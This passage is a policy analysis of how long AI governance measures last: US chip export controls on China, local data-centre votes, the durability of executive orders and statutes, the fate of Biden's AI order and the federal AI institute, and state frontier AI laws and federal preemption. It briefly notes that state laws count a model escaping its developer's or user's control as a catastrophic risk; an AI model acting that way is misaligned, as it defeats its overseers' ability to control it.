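A statute usually lasts longer than an executive rule, but the Blackwell ban could be an exception. If it becomes law in December 2026, its guaranteed 18 months end in mid-2028, before the next presidential election. The 30-day window may matter more, because it would give Congress a chance to stop a president from loosening the controls, as Trump did in 2025 without needing anyone's approval.

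### How much have the controls slowed China?

The most concrete evidence comes from satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on its buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside could use, and looked for water vapour and moving fans to see which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside.

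Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has as much compute as 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The figure for Horinger could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Even at 12%, the gap would be very large, and they expect it to last until at least 2028.

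Horinger is held back by a shortage of good enough chips rather than of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of electricity generation as its main strength against the United States. Huawei has the electricity but lacks good enough chips, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts its total output of compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

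A comparison of single sites leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure is right, Chinese companies were renting 12 times the compute at Horinger. That would also exceed the combined computing power of all the Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip of the period, that Cottier and Bye think Huawei had sold by March 2026 (907,000 chips at 0.76 of an H100 each, or about 690,000 H100s). The controls therefore blocked imports for years while still letting Chinese companies legally rent a very large amount of compute abroad.

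Cutting off access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres may hurt Chinese developers more than the earlier restrictions did. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all such access. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

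If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the chip rules. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, points out that in November the government and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) all at once.

Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. Faisal reports that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that federal investigators are looking into whether traders illegally rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show who rents its machines. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American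 officials can't know how China uses compute, or how it gets round the rules, unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls say the controls bought time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would get more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On that estimate, refusing the sale would delay China by two or three years.

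Others say the controls created Nvidia's strongest future competitor. Before October 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to use Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's were better and came with better software. Now domestic chips lead the Chinese market. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

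Switching hardware is easier for running a finished model than for training one, so DeepSeek's switch is weaker evidence than Meituan's would be if its claim is true. Companies also exaggerate. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with the gap that Cottier and Bye measured a year later.

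The controls could have both delayed China and sped up its replacement of foreign chips, since a country can depend less on foreign chips and still have far too few of its own. China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. The controls made that effort more urgent and gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

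Forecasts suggest the chokepoint will hold for several more years. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine, cancelling much of Huawei's gain. Huawei hopes to make up for its weaker chips by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built that way will not arrive until 2030. Software also slows Huawei down. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI calls the tools for Chinese chips unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

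Beijing's policy makes Washington's reversals especially damaging to US control. After the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials, having seen how quickly the supply could stop, discouraged companies from buying the chip. A three-month restriction can therefore start a search for substitutes that continues for years, even after Washington lifts the restriction. Switching the controls on and off risks combining the drawbacks of both policies, because China receives some advanced chips and still has a strong reason to replace them.

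Nvidia argues that selling to China would keep developers there dependent on its products by giving them cheap access. That might have worked before 2022, but the argument is much less convincing now because Beijing wants to end the dependence whatever Washington does.

### China's own chokepoints

China can use this kind of power too. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths, of which it refines about 90% of the world's supply. Neither country could have found substitutes in time for what the other was restricting, and within weeks both governments agreed to suspend their measures for a year.

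On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, by AsiaOne (2026), reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

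These controls would give China much less power than its rare earths do. An American company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, and several American developers sell better ones. The draft would matter more if a Chinese company built something that nobody else could offer.

### Local control of data-centre sites

Land, electricity and water give power over AI development to people who have no role in foreign policy. In November, 40 local votes went against data centres and one did not. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, breaks down the results.

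| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
| Approved six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval rules or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezonings and other steps towards construction | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement (the one result that favoured developers) | 1 |

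The headline result overstates how strong the restrictions are. Nine of the 40 votes had no legal force, and three of the measures expire after six months. Four more were separate rezonings in one town, Wilmington, Ohio.

The votes also came from places where opponents were well organised, so they are a poor guide to national opinion. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio. But the same article cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition in the state extends beyond a few towns.

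Opposition had already stopped many projects before the election. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, and that they blocked or delayed as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a figure of $68 billion for the second quarter, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the third.

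Those three figures add up to $262 billion. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) says that local opposition accompanied at least $260 billion in cancellations during the year. The totals are so close that the $260 billion may include projects that were delayed rather than cancelled. A delayed project can still go ahead, on the same land or somewhere else.

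### Does blocking a site change AI development?

When one place refuses a data centre, the company can usually build it somewhere else. Training does not have to happen near a model's users, so the company can look for sites across the country. Suppose it applies in ten places, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the company will probably get a site. It still loses time and money on the failed applications.

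The odds change when one decision covers many sites. Ruddock notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses, and that the next governor of Texas called for one during the campaign. A pause in Maine would affect the industry little, but Texas and Georgia are among the main places companies want to build, and losing both would force them to redo their plans.

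Even a ban on new data-centre sites would take a while to affect new models, and would do almost nothing to slow AI development next year. EconoTimes reports that most projects due in 2027 are already under way, and that the risk falls mainly on those planned for 2028 or later.

A long national shortage would slow development somewhat, but it might not slow the frontier developers most. They can outbid universities and small companies for the available compute, and they could also use data centres abroad. The November 2026 export rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying American-owned operators as long as the exporter reports the shipments. A town in Ohio could block a data centre and still have no effect on the model that would have been trained there. If the shortage did slow the frontier developers,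 it would also narrow the lead over China that the export controls are supposed to protect.

Local bans are fairly easy to challenge. State legislatures can often overrule towns, and a later vote can undo an earlier one. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have started fighting back and have won some cases.

Conditions on a data centre may last longer than bans because of Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which an investor loses bargaining power once a project is built. The owner of a finished data centre has to deal with the local utility and its regulator for decades. In Georgia, that regulator is the Public Service Commission. Democrats won control of it in November for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which data centres' effect on household bills was a major issue. The commission can make data centres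 pay more of the cost of new power plants, but its authority covers electricity, so it cannot decide which models a developer trains there or how well the developer tests them.

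## Which national rules survive a change of government?

Unlike a Georgia utility commission, a national government can order AI developers to test their models and report the results, but the next government may withdraw the order. Political scientists have found that American presidents and Congresses, on average, leave most of their predecessors' work in place. Technology policy has been much less stable.

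### How long executive orders last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied how long executive orders lasted between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates, for each year, the chance that a president revokes an order that has lasted until then. The model starts from a baseline risk and multiplies it by a factor for each circumstance, such as whether the sitting president disagrees with the one who signed the order. An order still in force in 2013 counts as having lasted at least until then.

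Thrower found that disagreement between presidents shortens the life of an executive order. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she adds that orders written during conflict between the branches of government last longer, which she attributes to better drafting and wider agreement.

In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rechecked these results and extended the data to January 2021. They found that the original dataset credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. After they corrected the errors, most of the results still depended on which other variables the model included. For example, conflict with Congress could seem to lengthen an order's life, shorten it or make no difference. The most consistent finding was that presidents revoke the orders of presidents they disagree with.

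Presidents revoked about 25% of the orders in the data, or about 1,600 of roughly 6,500. That share is misleadingly high, because one order Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 cancelled more than 360 others, about 23% of all revocations. The White House described those orders at the time as "obsolete or inactive". Without them, the share is about 20%.

Lowande and Poznansky also found that the average order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the presidential term after the one in which it was signed. A new president from the other party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points. The earlier worked example assumed that a hostile government cancels an order 60% of the time, which is far too high for an ordinary order.

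Presidents can also amend or supersede earlier orders without revoking them. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how Congress and public opinion limit presidents, reports that later orders altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted in more than one category.

### Why the average misleads for contested orders

Most executive orders are too routine to be contested. They reserve public land, adjust pay scales or, in one case, rename buildings after John F. Kennedy. New presidents target the orders that their party dislikes. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Barack Obama's on taking office in 2017. According to an article from Bowdoin College, Trump overturned 78 of Joe Biden's orders on the first day of his second term.

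Presidents can repeatedly reverse one another's executive orders when their parties disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one example, a rule about workplace notices. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, within weeks of taking office. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Obama's version required contractors to post a notice about the right to form a union.

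Then the reversals stopped. In 2019 Trump revoked a related Obama order on contractors' hiring, but the notice requirement still applied, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. The Department of Labor was still telling contractors to post Obama's notice in September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term. Perhaps the requirement no longer seemed important enough to fight over.

Counting Trump's terms separately, presidents had five chances to reverse the other party's version of this rule and did so three times. That happens to match the 60% in the worked example, though an order known for its reversals is not a fair sample. Still, the risk of reversal for an AI safety order that one party opposes is probably closer to 60% than to the average order's 11%.

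Some orders have effects that a later president can't undo. In 2015 Obama recalled grenade launchers, tracked armoured vehicles and some other military equipment from local police forces. The Defense Department destroyed much of it because it had no use for it. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but police did not end up with more military equipment, partly because less was left to hand out.

Lowande and Poznansky found the same pattern across the whole dataset. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders that moved property or staff, or did something else hard to undo, compared with 30% of the rest. For AI, this suggests that an order to report test results will lose its effect once a president revokes it, since developers can stop reporting. If an order led to a secure testing laboratory being built or past test results being published, the laboratory or the results would still exist after the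 order was revoked.

### When Congress changes its laws

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant laws passed by a strong, unified majority in Congress go longer without being amended than those passed by a mixed coalition. According to a summary of their project on Grantome, a database of research grants, simpler and less divisive laws also last longer.

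Laws from mixed coalitions last less well, even though they have supporters on both sides, probably because bargaining leaves many legislators with provisions they dislike and later try to change. A unified majority can write the law it wants. Maltzman and Shipan's results are discouraging for AI safety laws, which tend to be complex because they have to define technical thresholds and tests. But amendments can also make a law stricter, so a law that is soon amended has not always failed.

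Federal programmes are less permanent than their reputation suggests. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003, and found that Congress commonly restructured or ended them. Programmes were most at risk when the parties' strength in Congress had changed greatly since they began.

Outright repeal of a law is rarer. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, draws on a study of 60 years of bills that he wrote with Nathaniel Birkhead. Bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. Ragusa gives three reasons:

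- Legislators can win votes for a new law by adding things to it, but a repeal simply restores the old policy and leaves little to trade.
- People who benefit from a law organise to keep it.
- The party that passed the law does not want to give its opponents a victory.

Repeal is most likely in the first ten years after a law passes. It is also more likely when the majority party is united and has just won power after a long period in opposition. According to an earlier summary of the research (LSE, 2015), Congress is especially likely to repeal tax laws and often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends.

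Ragusa used this research to predict whether two of Biden's main industrial laws would survive the Republican Congress elected in 2024. He thought both the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy, had a good chance. He was right that Congress would not repeal them outright. But in July 2025 it ended or shortened many of the clean-energy tax credits, while raising the credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%.

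Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, looked at the three biggest campaigns since 1900 to repeal something Congress had passed. Opponents failed to repeal either the Affordable Care Act or the part of the 1947 Taft–Hartley Act that lets states limit union power. The campaign against Prohibition succeeded, even though the ban on alcohol was a constitutional amendment, the hardest kind of American law to reverse. The states ratified the amendment in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

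Opponents of Prohibition doubted from the start that it could be enforced, and they were right. A ban that millions of people ignore is hard to keep in law, whatever its legal form. Frontier AI rules have an advantage because they bind a handful of large companies, which are much easier to monitor than millions of drinkers.

### Net neutrality, 2015 to 2025

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic equally, so a provider can't slow down one video service to favour another. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, is run by five commissioners, and the president's party normally holds the majority. The FCC's policy on net neutrality changed with each president.

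| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FCC under Obama | Adopts net neutrality rules |
| December 2017 | FCC under Trump | Votes to repeal them, with effect from 2018 |
| April 2024 | FCC under Biden | Votes 3–2 along party lines to restore them |
| July and August 2024 | Federal appeals court | Suspends the new rules before they take effect |
| January 2025 | Federal appeals court | Strikes them down, 3–0 |

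The FCC could keep reversing its position on net neutrality because, under a doctrine called Chevron, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law as long as it was reasonable. Internet access did not fit clearly into the old communications laws, so Democratic and Republican commissions could each choose the reading they preferred. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. The law firm DWT's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) reports that the appeals court then asked the parties what that decision meant for net neutrality.

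In its final ruling, the appeals court interpreted the law for itself and ruled against the FCC. It wrote that *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations", in a passage quoted by the law firm Brownstein. Lawyers at Perkins Coie thought a Supreme Court appeal was very unlikely to succeed, and said consumers would notice no change because the 2024 rules had never taken effect.

The federal rules were therefore in force for about three of the ten years. The court's ruling made policy more stable by leaving the country with no federal rules, though states such as California kept their own. A future FCC would probably need a new law from Congress to restore the federal rules.

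Federal agencies would have the same problem if they tried to regulate frontier AI under laws that predate it. A developer could sue, and judges no longer have to accept the agency's view of what the old law covers. The agency would have a stronger case if Congress had clearly given it authority over AI models.

### The TikTok law

Few statutes have had as strong a start as the TikTok law. In March 2024 the House of Representatives passed an early version by 352 votes to 65, and President Biden signed the final version in April. The law gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept supporting TikTok could be fined up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

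Trump took office the day after the deadline and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump kept postponing enforcement for a year anyway. Some members of Congress from both parties objected, but they did not stop him.

The law still had some effect while the government was ignoring it. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for almost a month, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be punished. They had reason to be careful, because a later administration could have tried to collect the fines. ByteDance also had to keep negotiating. In January 2026 it completed a deal that gave control of the American business to a group of investors including Oracle, while ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

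The TikTok law probably forced a sale that would not have happened otherwise, but Trump decided when it happened and which buyers were acceptable. A statute can survive a change of government while control of it passes from Congress to the new president. This would be a serious risk for an AI safety law, because a president could use the threat of enforcement to win favours unrelated to safety from developers.

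### What remained of Biden's AI order

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Trump had promised during the campaign to cancel it.

The duty to report safety tests, which mattered most to frontier developers, ended with the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a reporting regulation in September 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office. A finished regulation would have taken longer to remove, perhaps months longer, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it repeals one. But the new government could have declined to enforce the regulation in the meantime, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

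Some of the positions and offices created under Biden lasted longer. Biden's order required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the Trump administration kept those positions when it rewrote the instructions for agencies in April 2025. It also kept the federal AI institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

| Period | Name | Main work |
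|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Testing advanced models and writing safety guidance |
| From June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary testing for security risks; evaluating foreign models; opposing burdensome foreign rules |
| By October 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Assessing the safety of new models |

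The institute was useful to the new government as well as the old one. It already had staff who could test models, and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it early access to theirs. The Trump administration was more interested in national security and competition with China than in AI safety generally, but it needed the same skills for those priorities. In 2025 the renamed center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it judged less capable and less secure than leading American ones.

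### What the federal AI institute does now

CAISI still exists and still has the job of assessing new AI models, but it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press investigation, reports that the White House's role has grown. CAISI is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

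Some work connected with CAISSI still reaches the public through partners. In October 2026 the AI company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark from the partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But publishing a benchmark doesn't show the public what the government found when it tested a model.

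If CAISI finds that a model is dangerous and publishes nothing, outsiders can't use the finding to press the developer for changes or tell whether the White House softened it. CAISI has therefore lasted as an organisation but has lost much of its value as a check on developers.

The institute's survival still has some value. A future government that wanted strict testing could appoint a director and start publishing again within weeks, as long as enough of the staff remained. Building a new institute would take much longer, particularly since AI companies can pay the same experts far more.

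### Trump's changes of position in 2026

AI policy can also change direction without an election. On 14 September 2026, Trump dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). On 4 October, he set up an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

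Trump's remarks in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

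The November remarks are more consistent with each other than with the September one. Trump seems willing to accept light safeguards if they don't slow American companies down, but nothing stricter. However, his position moved so far in two months that neither developers nor safety advocates can plan around it.

None of these remarks gave developers a new legal duty, and the task force may not have much lasting effect either. Lowande and Poznansky generally class task forces as presidential actions that are easy to undo, because they tend to borrow existing staff and produce recommendations. The Super Intelligence Force could be an exception if it gets its own budget and staff.

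The administration's actions also differed from Trump's statements. He called AI risks a hoax in September, but his White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released it. A government can drop an unpublished voluntary framework without a vote, order or public notice, and people outside the government might not find out.

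## What changes when states, the federal government and the EU all regulate the same companies?

A president can cancel a predecessor's order on AI in a day, but can't cancel a state or EU law. By the end of 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the EU all had laws on frontier developers, so these companies would still have legal duties if the federal government imposed none. But Congress can override all the state laws at once, and several members have tried to get it to do so.

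### Why several regulators are harder to defeat than one

Having several state regulators gives much less protection if Congress can override them all, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose each of three states has a 30% chance of repealing its law within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all three do so is 0.3³, or about 3%. If there is also a 20% chance that Congress overrides all three laws together (preemption), the chance of losing every state law rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%.

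A fourth state's law would barely improve those odds, because preemption would remove it too. EU rules would help much more, because Congress has no power over European law. If the EU also had a 30% chance of dropping its rules, the chance of losing all the rules would fall to about 7%.

A strict rule in one place can also change what a company does elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in 1995, after the state's limits on car exhaust, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect" for the EU. Bradford argues that a company will follow one regulator's rule worldwide when:

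- the market is too valuable to give up
- the regulator has the skill and authority to enforce the rule
- the rule is stricter than those elsewhere
- the rule covers something that can't easily move, such as sales to local consumers
- running separate versions would cost more than following the strict rule everywhere.

Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. Developers will not train a separate model for Illinois, and a company's website shows every reader the same safety policy. But a company can easily withhold a product from one region. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU. Rules about how developers test and secure a model are therefore likely to spread further than rules about what a product may do.

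CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, doubts that their similarities come from Europe exporting its model. The same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in most of the negotiations, and the compute threshold in most of the American bills came from Biden's 2023 order. If that is right, the laws agree partly because the same few companies helped to shape all of them. If those companies changed their minds, several laws could weaken together, so the regulators would be less independent than the calculation assumes.

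### From SB 1047 to three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to shut down their models, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters.

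Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The focus on large models therefore probably did not decide the veto. The two bills differ much more in what they require: SB 53 has no shutdown rule, no duties for compute providers and much less liability.

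New York and Illinois then copied most of California's text.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
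| Time to report if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in these states as well as in the rest of the country. All three laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a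 serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The main duty is to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so a developer that ignores its own policy breaks the law. But the developer writes the policy, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. None of the three states decides how much risk is too much or requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

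The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer is more likely to worry about the publicity, or about several violations at once.

### What the sponsors gave up

After the SB 1047 veto, state legislators moved from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. New York's sponsors made the largest concessions. The bill their legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million. It also required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

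Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version has no ban or audit requirement, and its maximum fine is one-tenth of the original. The sponsors also dropped whistleblower protections that had been in an early draft.

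California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept its audit requirement but delayed it until 2028, and barred its cities from regulating frontier models.

These concessions won over some of the companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis, while several technology trade groups opposed it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI later endorsed the common state model as "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws would serve as the national standard until Congress wrote one.

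Whether the sponsors gave up too much depends on what they could have passed instead. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed and those closest to existing industry practice became law. The surviving laws are probably durable because they require little that the more careful developers were not already doing.

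Illinois's audit requirement goes further, so it is the part most worth watching. It also has some effect outside Illinois, because the auditor checks whether a developer follows the same safety framework that Californians and New Yorkers rely on. But opponents have until January 2028 to get the requirement delayed or removed.

### Attempts to override the states

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
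| Mid-2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order against state AI laws | No state law cancelled |
| March 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
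| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal that federal law already overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal in November |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill | No House vote by mid-September |
| November 2026 | A revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand | Only a summary published by late November |

Before the Senate vote, the moratorium's supporters had offered to shorten it to five years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It failed so badly partly because state officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. State officials are organised, unlike the scattered public that safety rules protect, and they lose authority if Congress preempts them. State AI laws therefore have defenders that a federal safety rule would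 lack.

The June 2026 draft offered the states more in return. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead sponsors, explains that it would have "federalized" the three frontier laws. Large developers everywhere would have faced outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have raised the federal AI institute's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, so a president who lost interest could not end enforcement alone.

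The draft, though, would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing any law specifically about AI development. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that this would turn a minimum that states may exceed into a maximum. Three years is also a long time in this industry, since the best public model three years before the draft appeared was GPT-4.

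The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the preemption to new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. ARI welcomed some of the changes but pointed out that the bill would override state laws at once, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up. If Congress passed the bill and a later government underfunded that system, developers could end up with weaker duties than they had before.

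*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved had reached the floor by mid-September. After the midterms, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which weaker state laws would give way and more protective ones would stand. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but two different auditing systems are much harder to compare, and a developer could spend years in court arguing over which is more protective.

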